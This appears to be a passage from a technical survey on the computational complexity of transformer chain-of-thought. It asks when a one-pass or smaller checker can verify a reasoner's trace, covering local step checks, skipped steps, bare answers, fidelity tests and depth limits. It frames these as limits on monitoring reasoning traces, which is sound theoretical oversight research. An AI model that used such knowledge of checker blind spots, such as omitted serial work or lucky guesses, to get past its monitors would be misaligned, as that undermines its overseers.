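| 1 | 0 | 1 | None | ( from the input | seek, (, right |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | None | ) from the input | match, X, left |
| 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | Token 1 | ( | seek, X, right |
| 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 2 | Token 2 | X | seek, X, right |
| 5 | 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | None | Blank | check, blank, left |

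Token 4 shows why the model has to look up the last visit to a cell. The input still has a closing bracket in cell 2, so a model that reread it would cross out the same bracket again and look for a second partner. The correct symbol, X, is in token 2. After token 5, the machine walks back to the start, finds only X's, and accepts.

Attention makes the first step awkward, since it computes averages and not sums. At position i the model gets the sum of the moves divided by i, and i is different at every position. Merrill and Sabharwal get rid of the i by using the normalisation that transformers already contain, which scales a vector to a fixed length. For a cell x, the model forms the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and scales it to length 1. Dividing x and 1 by the same i doesn't change the direction of this vector, so the scaled version depends only on x. If φ(x) is the scaled vector, then for two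 cells q and k

φ(q) · φ(k) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

This equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise, so attention can use it as a score to find earlier visits to the same cell. A small bonus for later tokens gives the most recent visit the highest score.

The differences in score are tiny. For cells 2 and 3 the product is 0.99, but for cells 100 and 101 it is only about five billionths below 1. The construction therefore needs more bits of precision as the trace gets longer, and hard attention to pick out the top score. It also needs two small changes to the standard architecture: a mask that hides the current token from itself, and normalisation that can act on part of a vector.

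### Does this work with softmax attention?

Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers with an unlimited trace are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Like the simulation above, their proof used hard attention. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, so it barely favors a position whose score is only a few billionths higher than the others. Multiplying the scores would enlarge the differences, but Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the multiplier would have to keep growing with the length of the text.

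*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the lookup by simulating a counter machine, which has a few counters instead of a tape. Each step changes the counters by fixed amounts, and the next step depends only on the machine's state and on which counters are at zero. The model writes a token for each step, so it can work out the value of every counter by counting how often each kind of step occurs in the text. For instance, to decide whether a text contains an even number of a's, the machine keeps subtracting two from their count. Given four a's, the model writes the token for "subtract two" twice, finds that 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, and accepts.

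When the order of the letters in a text matters, the model first has to turn the text into numbers by writing dummy tokens until the length of the whole text, written in binary, spells out the input. For an input of 40 letters, that takes more than a trillion tokens. The model also needs relative position encodings, which adjust attention scores according to where two tokens stand. Without them, the class of programs that the proof relies on can't even recognise palindromes. So the theorem shows what is possible in principle with softmax, but it has little bearing on traces short enough to generate in practice. In experiments, transformers did learn some such tasks. They were trained to recognise prime numbers and other arithmetic patterns in inputs of up to 100 symbols. With relative position encodings and binary numbers, they were right on every test input of up to 300 symbols.

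Brösamle and Eckstein keep the trace short by enlarging the model. If the number of layers and the vector width can grow logarithmically with the machine's running time, softmax transformers need only about one token per step. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, would be precise enough for traces of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. In their experiments, small transformers learned to solve Sudokus by imitating a search algorithm. Six-layer models did badly on the longest traces, which had about 16,000 tokens. Using eight layers fixed the problem, while doubling the precision to 32 bits made almost no difference.

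### How long does a trace have to be?

A simulation shows that a certain number of tokens is enough, but a more efficient trace might be much shorter. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few results rule this out. The main ones are in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and apply to unique hard attention. The table leaves out constant factors.

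| Task | Tokens needed | Tokens in the best known trace |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY of n bits | n | n |
| Multiplying two n-digit binary numbers | n | n log n |
| Finding the median of n numbers | n | n |
| Finding out whether one can get from A to B, given e one-way roads between v places | e log v | e log v |

For multiplication, the bound holds even for computing a single digit in the middle of the product. The trace that comes close to the bound uses the Fourier transform, while the method taught in school takes about n² tokens. For the road network, e log v is roughly the length of the input, because the input lists each road by the two places it connects. So the trace has to grow in proportion to the input for this task too.

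A hard-attention transformer needs a trace that grows at least linearly with n to compute PARITY on n bits. Each head reads only one position at a time, but the proof must account for the fact that which position it reads can depend on the entire input. For example, a single head can tell whether all n bits are 1 by attending to a 0 if there is one. The proof therefore fixes some of the input bits in advance, choosing values that draw the heads' attention. Each vector in the model then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with n. With H heads per layer and L layers, fixing about c·H·L·T more bits determines every token in a trace of length T. If T grows more slowly than n, some bits are still free but can no longer affect the answer, which is a contradiction because flipping any bit changes the parity.

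Amiri and colleagues use the same method to show that a regular language needs either no trace or a linear one. They also prove that a trace of only dots doesn't help with PARITY unless it is longer than any polynomial in n, so the content of the tokens matters as well as the extra passes.

Transformers trained on PARITY with up to 500 bits still succeeded when they wrote only every third running parity, but not when they skipped many more. On the median task, leaving out every second step caused failures. The theorem does not cover such constant factors.

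These bounds are worst-case results and don't carry over to softmax attention. Chiang and Cholak's constructions show that a softmax transformer can, in principle, compute PARITY with no trace. It is an open problem whether some other kind of attention allows short traces that a model can also learn.

Merrill and Sabharwal's bound gives a limit that also covers average hard attention. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes r(n) tokens in about r(n)² + n² steps, so a problem that requires n⁶ steps needs a trace of at least about n³ tokens, and n³ is a billion for an input of 1,000 symbols. The time hierarchy theorem proves, without relying on any conjecture, that P contains such problems.

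### What a checker has to read

A checker that reads the reasoner's whole trace has to read at least as many tokens as the reasoner needs to solve the problem. If the reasoner has unique hard attention, it can't shrink a correct trace for PARITY or multiplication to a few lines, however it is trained. A very short trace for such a task would mean the model had guessed or could solve the task for only some inputs.

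Common algorithms need less text than simulating a Turing machine would. A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach a distant cell, which can turn t steps of an ordinary program into t² steps. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write a log of memory changes, each with an address and the new value. This takes about t·log²(n + t) tokens, or t·log(n + t) if the program doesn't multiply or divide. Ignoring constant factors, sorting 1,000 items takes about 140,000 tokens, compared with up to 10 million for the Turing machine. The method requires either vectors that grow slightly with the length of the text or an additional recurrent layer.

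The reasoner doesn't have to keep all this text in its context. Brösamle and Eckstein let the model stop from time to time, write a summary of the machine's tape and state, and continue from the summary alone. The context then has to be only as long as the memory the computation uses. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, achieve something similar with a model of fixed size, but use more tokens per step. In the Sudoku experiments, a 12-layer model trained only on puzzles with traces of up to 4,096 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles. Each of those took between one and nine million tokens. Anyone checking such a solution by following the search would have to read all those tokens, although a finished Sudoku is easy to check directly.

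### Where the extra power comes from

A long trace lets a model solve problems far beyond the reach of any single pass (if TC0 ≠ P) without changing its weights. This supports Korbak et al.'s case for monitoring, since the extra work has to go through the text. He et al. show that if a trace raises a model's accuracy on a task above the best that constant-depth computation can achieve, then no constant-depth computation could have written that trace, even approximately. Its tokens must build on one another in a chain of steps that gets longer as the problem grows. In the paper's experiments on group word problems, small transformers were always right when they could use their traces, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the text.

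The theorems don't guarantee that a reader could follow the text, or that training will teach a model to write it. Every token comes from a full pass, so a model can also do anything that fits into a single pass, such as sorting a short list, without writing it down.

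## When can a single pass verify a long trace?

A one-pass checker cannot redo the work in a long trace if that work is beyond constant-depth circuits. It may still be able to verify the trace, because the reasoner has written down its intermediate results and the checker can test them all at the same time without having to derive them.

### Testing every step at once

Suppose a trace for a problem x consists of the steps t₁, t₂, …, t_T. A local check is a test of one step that reads only x, the step itself and a bounded number of earlier steps. If a constant-depth circuit can carry out the local check, then a constant-depth circuit can also verify the whole trace:

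1. It runs a copy of the local check on every step, all in parallel.
2. It tests whether the last step states the reasoner's answer.
3. It joins all the results with one AND gate.

If the local check takes 20 levels of gates, verifying the whole trace takes 21. A longer trace needs more gates but no more levels.

The method is sound by induction. If every test passes, the first step follows from the problem, the second follows from the problem and the first, and so on up to the answer. The induction has as many stages as the trace has steps, but it is part of the soundness proof, so the checker never has to carry it out. It does require that each step rely only on earlier ones. If steps 4 and 7 could cite each other, both could pass and still be false.

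The checker also has to know which earlier steps to look at. In some traces, position determines this, for example when each line follows from the one before. In others, the reasoner can cite the lines it uses. Without citations, a circuit can try every combination of earlier lines, but the last line of a 1,000-line trace already has about half a million pairs of earlier lines to try.

In a transformer, attention can fetch the earlier steps, and a feed-forward network can then check the step at each position. A later layer detects whether any check failed. The causal mask hides later text, so each result depends only on the trace up to that point, and the first rejection marks the first error. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a verifier as a function that judges every prefix of a trace, and allows it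 to answer arbitrarily after the first faulty step. When steps can be checked locally, a single pass is enough to find an error, whereas binary search needs several.

All of this depends on what the reasoner writes down. According to *Verify to Amplify* (2026), step-level verification is possible because a chain of thought exposes its intermediate steps.

### Six shuffles, one mistake

The cup-shuffling task shows how the local check works. Five cups start in places 1 to 5 in the order ABCDE. The input lists six shuffles from the group A5, and the reasoner writes the arrangement after each one. These arrangements are the running products of the shuffles. Suppose the reasoner makes a mistake at the third shuffle and then continues correctly from its wrong result.

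| Step | Shuffle | True arrangement | Written in the trace | Follows from the line before | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap places 1 and 2, and 3 and 4 | BADCE | BADCE | BADCE | Pass |
| 2 | Move 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | DBACE | DBACE | DBACE | Pass |
| 3 | Swap places 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 | DECAB | DEABC | DECAB | Fail |
| 4 | Move 3 → 4 → 5 → 3 | DEBCA | DECAB | DECAB | Pass |
| 5 | Move 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1 | ADEBC | BDECA | BDECA | Pass |
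| 6 | Swap places 1 and 5, and 2 and 3 | CEDBA | AEDCB | AEDCB | Pass |

Every line from step 3 on is wrong, including the answer, but only one test fails. Step 4 passes because it follows from step 3 as written. One failure is enough for the AND gate to reject the trace.

The pattern is different if someone alters a single line of a correct trace. If step 3 is changed to DEABC and every other step keeps its true arrangement, the checks at steps 3 and 4 both fail, even though the arrangement at step 4 is correct. The first failure is still at the altered line.

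Each test compares three items: the previous arrangement, the shuffle and the new arrangement. Each item has 60 possible values, so there are 60³ = 216,000 combinations, of which 3,600 are correct. A lookup table can hold them all. He et al. point out that verifying the whole trace this way needs only a small circuit per position and one AND to combine the results. The verification is therefore in AC0, so a constant-precision transformer can do it if its vectors are wide enough.

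A checker could multiply six shuffles itself. It cannot multiply a long list of them in one pass if TC0 ≠ NC1, but the local check works for lists of any length.

### Checking a route and finding one

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same contrast in an appendix to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. They treat reasoning as a path through a directed graph, in which the nodes are intermediate conclusions and an edge from u to v means that v follows from u. A solution is a path from a source s to a target t.

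Deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from node s to node t is NL-complete. If TC0 ≠ NL, no single pass can do this for every graph, but a single pass can check any path that the reasoner lists. To verify a path v₀, v₁, …, v_k, a circuit tests whether v₀ is s, v_k is t, and the graph contains an edge from each listed node to the next. It can run all these tests in parallel.

Feng and colleagues state a stronger result, which is wrong. They argue that finding a path is beyond even TC1, the class of circuits with majority gates and logarithmic depth, unless NL = TC1. But such circuits can always decide whether a path exists. For every pair of nodes, a circuit first checks whether the second can be reached from the first in at most two steps, by looking for a node in between. Repeating this with the results covers four steps, then eight, so ten rounds are enough for a graph of 1,024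 nodes. Their conclusion about transformers still holds, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers is limited to TC0 anyway.

They also claim that finding a path can stay hard after the model has memorised the graph during training, but this is true only if a question includes more than a source and a target. A graph with n nodes has n² source-target pairs, so a model with room to store every edge also has room to store the answer for every pair. The task can be hard again if each question also includes a set of starting facts, because there are 2ⁿ possible sets.

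Some conclusions require several premises at once. Feng and colleagues model them with and-or graphs, in which an "and" node counts as reached only when all its predecessors are. Deciding whether a target is reachable is P-hard, so no single pass can do it for all such graphs unless TC0 = P. A path no longer proves that the target is reachable, because it shows only one premise of each conclusion. A checkable trace lists every conclusion in the order of derivation, and checking a line means finding all its premises among the earlier lines. A wide AND gate can handle many premises at once, so the check still has constant depth.

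Finding an answer can be hard even when it requires no search. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) studies graphs made of two separate chains. The model gets the edges in arbitrary order and a starting node, and has to name the last node of that node's chain. Each node leads to at most one other, but a single pass still cannot solve the task at every length if TC0 ≠ NC1. A one-layer transformer can solve it almost perfectly by writing down the nodes in order, and a checker can look up each move in the list of edges.

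They also construct a model that moves back and forth along the right chain for an arbitrarily long time before reaching the end. Its answers are almost always right, but a checker that accepts only forward moves would reject its traces. A checker that also accepts backward moves would pass them and still be sound, since backward moves stay on the chain too. The designer of a local check has to decide which steps count as legitimate, and too narrow a choice makes the check less complete.

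### A checkable format for every problem in NP

Every problem in NP has a proof format that constant-depth circuits can verify with local checks, even without majority gates. This follows from the construction used to prove the Cook–Levin theorem, which states that every problem in NP can be translated into the problem of satisfying a logical formula.

A one-pass checker may be unable to run the polynomial-time program that checks solutions to an NP problem, but it can verify a complete record of the run. The record is a grid in which each row shows a Turing machine's tape at one step, with a mark for the head's position and the machine's state. The first row contains the problem and the proposed solution. The head moves by at most one cell per step, so the content of a cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The local check compares these four cells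 with the machine's rules. Other tests check that the first row matches the problem and that the last row contains an accepting state, and one AND gate combines all the results.

A program that runs for 1,000 steps leaves a grid of up to a million cells, so the reasoner may have to write far more than the solution, but the length remains polynomial. In return, the check is strictly sound, meaning that no text passes if the problem has no solution.

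The checker can also translate the problem itself. *Amplifying Lower Bounds by Means of Self-Reducibility* (Allender and Koucký, 2009) notes that most natural NP-complete problems remain complete even if only AC0 circuits may do the translating. A single pass can therefore turn a timetabling problem into a logical formula and test whether the values in the trace make every clause true.

In the computer simulations that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, transformers usually write traces that are less convenient to check than the grid. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, for example, the head's position depends on all the earlier moves, and the number of these grows with the trace. Majority gates can compute all the positions in parallel, so a one-pass checker with logarithmic precision can still verify the trace.

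The grid proves only that a solution exists. A finished timetable shows that a timetable without clashes is possible, but nobody knows a format that would prove the opposite in polynomial length for every school, and most theorists doubt that there is one. For Hex on boards of any size, short proofs of who wins exist only if NP = PSPACE. (Debates and other interactive formats can take a weak checker further.)

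### What happens when the trace skips steps?

The reasoner may leave out part of the computation between two written steps. Suppose it writes the arrangement of the cups only after every k-th of n shuffles. To test one line, the checker must then combine k shuffles in a single pass, which it can do only if k is small enough.

A lookup table can combine m shuffles if it has an entry for each of the 60ᵐ possible lists. It has at most n entries as long as m is at most log n / log 60. For a longer gap, a circuit can combine the shuffles in a tree. It splits the k shuffles into groups of m, looks up the result of every group at once, and repeats the process on the shorter list of results. Each round adds a fixed number of levels, and r rounds combine mʳ shuffles. If n is about a million, m can be 3, because 60³ is 216,000, and four rounds combine 3⁴ = 81 shuffles. For any fixed number of rounds,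 the depth stays constant while the gap grows polylogarithmically, meaning like a power of log n.

The tree no longer has constant depth if k is a fixed power of n, such as √n, because the number of rounds then grows with n. No other method works either, unless TC0 = NC1. To see why, suppose that a one-pass checker could verify traces that skip √n shuffles at a time. It would then be possible to multiply any list of k shuffles as follows:

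1. Extend the list to k² shuffles by adding shuffles that move nothing.
2. Guess an arrangement p and write it on every line of the trace, one line for every k shuffles.
3. Run the checker, which accepts exactly if p is the true result of the first k shuffles.
4. Do this for all 60 possible guesses in parallel and keep the one that passes.

The result would be a constant-depth circuit for the A5 word problem with size polynomial in k. Such a circuit exists only if TC0 = NC1. The same argument works for any other fixed power of n. Neither argument covers the values of k in between, such as k = 2^√(log n), which grows faster than every power of log n but more slowly than every power of n.

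Splitting a computation into blocks also shows that a weak lower bound would be enough to prove TC0 ≠ NC1. Suppose constant-depth circuits could multiply n shuffles with n³ wires. A list of n shuffles splits into n⁰·⁹ blocks of n⁰·¹ shuffles. Each block needs n⁰·³ wires, so one round takes n¹·² wires, and ten rounds reduce the list to a single result. Allender and Koucký use this idea to show that certain NC1 problems, including the evaluation of true-or-false formulas, either have constant-depth circuits with slightly more than n wires or have none of polynomial size. A lower bound of n¹·⁰¹ wires at every constant depth would therefore separate the two classes. The bounds they cite are too weak for this because the exponent approaches 1 as the circuits get deeper.

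Trained models may fail even at gaps between written steps that theory allows. He et al. trained four-layer transformers to write only every k-th running product for lists of 16 to 128 shuffles from A5. The models reached full accuracy when they wrote every product but stayed at chance when they skipped any, even at k = 2, where a lookup table with 216,000 entries is enough. The experiment tested writing traces rather than checking them, but a checker would need the same table.

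Natural-language proofs leave out steps that the author considered obvious, and a shallow test isn't guaranteed to be able to fill them in. For example, gpt-oss-120B supplied a missing justification in one of the olympiad proofs that Naik and colleagues examined. A checker that can't fill such gaps reliably can remain sound by rejecting the trace, but it will then also reject correct proofs that are too brief for it.

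### When the trace is only an answer

In the extreme case, the reasoner writes only its answer. He et al. argue that a constant-depth circuit that can verify this answer can also solve the problem. Their argument holds if there are few possible answers, because a circuit can test them all in parallel, as it did with the 60 arrangements. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so a one-pass checker that could reliably judge a bare "yes" could answer the question itself.

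If TC0 ≠ NC1, a one-pass checker that sees only a random list of cup shuffles and a claimed result has a balanced accuracy of about 50% at infinitely many list lengths. He et al. draw on a theorem that Miles and Viola proved in 2013 under the same assumption. At those lengths, constant-depth circuits behave almost identically on completely random lists of A5 shuffles and on random lists with one particular result, so the checker accepts true and false claims at almost the same rate. If the trace contains the running products, the accuracy can be 100%.

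The argument fails if the number of possible answers grows faster than every polynomial. Multiplication is in TC0, so a single pass can confirm that two given numbers greater than 1 multiply to a given number of 2,000 digits. The smaller factor may have up to 1,000 digits, which leaves around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to test in parallel. No published method finds such factors in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. The factors are therefore all the proof a checker needs, and He and colleagues' remark does not apply to factoring.

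Balcan and colleagues give an example using logical formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment of true and false values. Testing an assignment is easy, but no randomised algorithm can find the satisfying one in polynomial time if, as is widely conjectured, NP differs from RP, the class of problems that such algorithms can solve with a small one-sided error.

A verifier can be turned into a solver if the problem has only one acceptable trace, there are few possible steps at each point, and the verifier rejects any step that departs from the trace. A program can then try each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, and repeat this for every later step. For 1,000 shuffles of five cups, with 60 options for each line, this takes at most 60,000 runs of the verifier. The program can test the 60 options for one line in parallel, but it cannot start on the next line until one of them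 has passed. It therefore needs 1,000 rounds in sequence, so this solver does not contradict the limits on a single pass.

### Reading an answer and checking an argument

A reasoning model gives its answer in one more pass after its trace ends. From this, He and colleagues derive what they call the Locality theorem:

succₙ(π) ≤ dec(π; d, s).

The left side is the accuracy of the model π on problems of length n. The right side is the best accuracy of any circuit of depth at most d and size at most nˢ, given the problem and the model's finished trace. The constants d and s depend only on the model. The proof is that the model's own final pass is such a circuit. All the serial work is therefore done when the trace ends, and a single pass can read off the answer.

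A model can read the answer off a trace without following the argument. He et al. shuffled the sentences in the traces of four open models on competition mathematics, and accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. When they kept only the first half of each trace, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of one set of problems, and that half already stated the correct answer in 38% of cases. The final pass seems mostly to find the sentence that contains the answer.

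He and colleagues also construct two transformers for the A5 word problem that differ only in how they treat a finished trace. Both write the running products followed by many copies of the final result. One then answers with the arrangement that occurs most often in the trace. The other runs the local check on every line and, if any line fails, gives a fixed answer unrelated to the problem. Both are always right on their own traces, so telling them apart by accuracy requires a damaged trace. Shuffling the trace's tokens leaves the first transformer's answers correct but drops the second's accuracy almost to chance.

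He and colleagues apply the theorem to process reward models, which grade each step of another model's reasoning. They conclude that a grader can check a trace in a single pass only if each step follows by a shallow computation from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. If a step depends on serial work that the trace omits, the grader must redo that work to judge the step.

The warning about hidden work is sound for steps with few possible outcomes, though it follows from the argument about gaps and not from the Locality theorem, which concerns only reading the answer. But the condition is too strict. The grader only needs a shallow test for each step, however hard the step was to find. For example, a single pass can check a factorisation even though, as far as anyone knows, a shallow computation can't derive it from the number. The test may also read all the earlier steps if it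 has constant depth, as when majority gates add up the moves of a Turing machine. Even where such a test exists, a trained grader may not have learned it.

### Would the reasoner have written this?

An overseer may also want to know whether the reasoner's weights would produce a given trace, for instance because someone could have altered it. This property, fidelity, is independent of validity, which is whether the argument holds.

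A model with the reasoner's weights can check fidelity in one pass by testing, at every position, whether it would write that token after the ones before it. Theorists use the same method to prove that very short traces add little power. Ran-Milo and colleagues note in their version of the proof that these tests can all run in parallel, because the trace already supplies the tokens each one needs. The depth is therefore constant for traces of any length. In practice, an ordinary forward pass over the whole text makes all these predictions at once, so a trace that took 10,000 passes to write can be checked in one.

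The method assumes that the reasoner always writes its most likely token. If the reasoner samples instead, many traces are possible, and the checker can only calculate how likely this one was, unless it has the random numbers the reasoner used. The check also requires the reasoner's weights, which a smaller model does not have.

A trace can pass the fidelity test and still be wrong, because the model may make the same mistake every time. A correct proof written by a mathematician would almost certainly fail the test. For the running products, if the reasoner multiplies correctly, a trace passes the fidelity test exactly when it is correct, because each position has only one right token.

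Developers sometimes use a form of fidelity as a stand-in for validity. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a verifier model scores several solutions by the total log-probability it assigns to their tokens, then selects the one with the highest score. This measures how closely a solution resembles what the verifier would write, so a mistake the verifier is likely to make can also score well. The score still carries some information about correctness. For most of the small models they tested, choosing among several solutions this way gave more correct answers than taking the first one, and the best verifier was usually a different model from the one that wrote the solutions.

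Fidelity limits how much work a trace can skip, because whatever the reasoner computed between two consecutive tokens of an unedited trace fits into a single pass of its own weights. Larger gaps appear when the checker receives a summary, or a tidy solution that the reasoner wrote after much longer working. They can also appear when the reasoner guesses. A lucky guess takes one pass to write and satisfies the fidelity test, but confirming it may require all the serial work that the reasoner skipped.

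## What if the checker has fewer layers or fewer reasoning tokens?

The limits on a single pass apply to strong and weak models alike. Models with two layers and with 200 layers both stay within TC0, because neither number grows with the length of the text. Letting both models write reasoning tokens doesn't separate them either, since the theory assigns the same class, P, to all fixed-size transformers that may write polynomially many tokens. Complexity classes alone are therefore no reason to think that a small model will fail to check a large one.

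The complexity classes describe how the resources a task needs grow with input length, but a real model can only process text up to the length of its context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Within any such limit, every task has a shallow solution in principle, because a circuit could store the answer to every possible input. For lists of 20 shuffles from A5, that table would need 60²⁰ entries, which is more than 10³⁵. Whether a real checker can do a task therefore depends on how many layers, how much width and how many tokens the task takes at a given length.

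### What one missing layer can cost

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that for every number of layers L, there is a task that L + 1 layers solve easily but L layers cannot solve unless the model is very wide. Their proof does not rely on any conjecture. The task is to look up a value through L tables in a row. For L = 2, imagine a prompt that lists, in this order:

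- the price of every product in every size
- the product that each customer wants
- today's customer and the size

To find the price, a model has to look up the customer's product and then the price of that product in the right size. With three layers, the last position can collect the customer and the size in the first, look up the product in the second and look up the price in the third.

A model with two layers would have to do some of this work in advance. The position that lists a customer's product can look back at the price list, but it can't see the size, which comes later in the text. It could fetch the price for every size, but then its vector needs room for all of them. In the general task, each further layer comes with a larger table at the start of the prompt and another detail at the end. An L-layer model fails whenever

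H · d · p ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ),

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is the length of each head's vectors and p is the precision in bits. With L + 1 layers, a fixed number of heads, logarithmic precision and vectors of polylogarithmic length are enough.

The proof treats the model as a group of players who each hold one table. In each layer, a player can question the players who come earlier in the prompt, and the product H · d · p limits the length of their replies. The earlier players can't use these questions in later layers, because the mask hides from them any text that comes after their own. Layer by layer, the proof finds large sets of tables that the later players cannot tell apart. After L layers, the last player has received the same replies for many versions of the largest table, even though these versions require different answers.

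This bound applies only to extremely long prompts. In a model with 32 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, H · d · p is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. The inequality holds only for prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens if the model has one layer, and at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ if it has two. So the theorem proves that a missing layer can matter, but doesn't show that this affects any checker in use.

It also depends on the mask. An encoder, a transformer in which every position can attend to the whole text, needs only about log L layers for the same task, because it can combine neighbouring tables in pairs. Chen and colleagues show that proving a similar bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on circuit lower bounds. Their result doesn't require such a breakthrough because it covers only narrow models with a mask. The task is still in TC0, since a constant-depth circuit can look up a fixed number of tables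 in a row.

A checker can make up for the missing layers by writing out reasoning tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that a one-layer decoder with few parameters solves the task if it writes L tokens, one for each lookup.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) shows that extra width cannot always make up for missing layers. Its models use softmax attention without position encodings and round every number to a fixed precision, except for the sums inside attention. The task is to recognise strings with a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's. For example, aabbbab has four blocks. The first layer can mark each b that has an a somewhere before it, the second can mark each a that has such a b before it, and so on. A model with k layers can recognise strings with exactly k + 2 blocks, but not strings with exactly k + 3, however wide it is. This is also proved outright,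 for a single set of weights that has to work at every length.

Trained models came close to this prediction. With one to nine layers, they scored at least 95% at the largest number of blocks that the theory allows, and between 22% and 77% with one more block. In theory, ten layers are enough for 12 blocks, but the ten-layer models scored only 62%. The task would be easy for a model that can compare neighbouring tokens, since it would only need to count the changes. Yang and colleagues also prove a depth hierarchy for models with common position encodings.

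### How much further does each extra layer reach?

The number of cup shuffles a transformer can track grows exponentially with its number of layers, because each round of combining neighbouring shuffles halves the list. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this idea to show that a transformer can recognise every regular language, which includes tracking shuffled cups, if its number of layers may grow like log n, where n is the input length. Such a transformer can also decide whether a route connects two places on a map. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do either at every input length.

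Their construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for a string of n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up, so four more layers double the length a model can handle. A model with 32 layers can handle 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and about 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) A 32-layer checker and an 80-layer reasoner are in the same class, but this method lets the reasoner multiply lists 4,096 times as long in one pass. These lengths are lower bounds, so a better method might let the checker handle longer strings.

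On maps, context length may limit the checker before the number of layers does. The construction uses 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n places, so 32 layers are enough for 128 places and 80 for about two billion. But it also needs n² tokens for the map and n³ filler tokens as working space, which comes to over two million tokens for 128 places. A context window of 256,000 tokens limits the method to 63 places, for which 30 layers are enough.

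Width is a poor substitute for layers in tracking shuffles. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a model with a fixed number of layers can track shuffles at every input length n only if its width grows faster than every power of n. A few extra reasoning tokens do not help much either. A model stays within TC0 if its reasoning trace grows logarithmically with n, but it can go beyond TC0 if its number of layers grows at that rate.

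Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on A5 with models of 6 to 24 layers. They trained each model on 100 million lists, with the correct running product as the target at every position, and recorded the furthest position at which it was still at least 95% accurate. For each size they kept the best of several runs. The results fit the formula

layers = 4.8 · log₂(shuffles) − 15.8,

which gives about 23 shuffles for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the construction. When they kept the depth at six layers and varied the width from 128 to 1,024, each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors with several hundred trillion entries to match 24 layers.

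He and colleagues made similar measurements on smaller models, with vectors of length 512 and eight heads. They measured the tracked prefix, which is the longest initial stretch of the list on which a model, without writing a trace, gets every running product right at least 90% of the time.

| Layers | Shuffles tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

For a given number of layers, the tracked prefix levelled off as the lists got longer. Doubling the layers almost quadrupled it, which looks closer to quadratic growth than exponential, but three points are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The last value may also be too low, because the comparison used lists of at most 128 shuffles. The two studies' absolute numbers don't match because their thresholds and training differ. For example, He and colleagues' four-layer models tracked more shuffles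 than the formula gives for six layers. All of these models also did better than the construction, whose formula gives eight layers only a single symbol, but they had to be right only on most random lists, while the construction has to be right on every list.

In both studies, a difference in depth that doesn't change a model's complexity class determined what the model could do at ordinary lengths. If an eight-layer reasoner of this kind states only the combined effect of 100 shuffles, a four-layer checker can't confirm the result in one pass, but it can by writing out the running products itself.

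### Solving the problem again with fewer tokens

A checker that judges an answer by solving the problem again needs enough tokens to do so. Le and colleagues prove that for every trace length r(n) that is at least n and grows reasonably smoothly, and for every ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

The symbol ⊊ means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left and more. For example, some transformer solves a certain problem with about n²·⁰¹ tokens, but no transformer solves it with any fixed multiple of n² tokens.

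The proof relates tokens to computing time. A Turing machine can reproduce a trace of r tokens in about r³ steps, and a transformer can reproduce r⁹ steps of a Turing machine with about r⁹ tokens. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problem takes more than r³ steps but no more than r⁹. A transformer with about r⁹ tokens can therefore solve a problem that one with r tokens cannot, but the proof does not show whether a smaller increase would help.

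Le and colleagues use padding, an old technique from complexity theory, to narrow the gap. Suppose n tokens were always as good as n², and take a problem that some transformer solves with n³ tokens.

1. Add about n¹·⁵ stars to the end of every input. The padded input has a length N of roughly n¹·⁵, so n³ tokens are now only about N² tokens.
2. By assumption, some transformer then solves the padded problem with about N tokens.
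3. To solve the original problem, a transformer can write the stars itself and then continue as in step 2. It writes about 2n¹·⁵ tokens in all, which is less than n² for large n.

For an input of 100 symbols, a trace of a million tokens would shrink to about 2,100, leaving out constant factors. So n³ tokens would be no better than n², and therefore no better than n. Repeating the argument with larger powers shows that n⁵ and then n⁹ tokens would be no better than n, which contradicts the first step of the proof. Much of the technical work is in making a transformer ignore the stars when it should, since attention normally covers the whole text.

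For some problems, a checker with a budget of r(n) tokens can't reproduce an answer for which the reasoner used r(n)¹·¹ tokens. More layers or wider vectors don't help if depth and width stay fixed as n grows, so this limit can apply even when the checker is the larger model.

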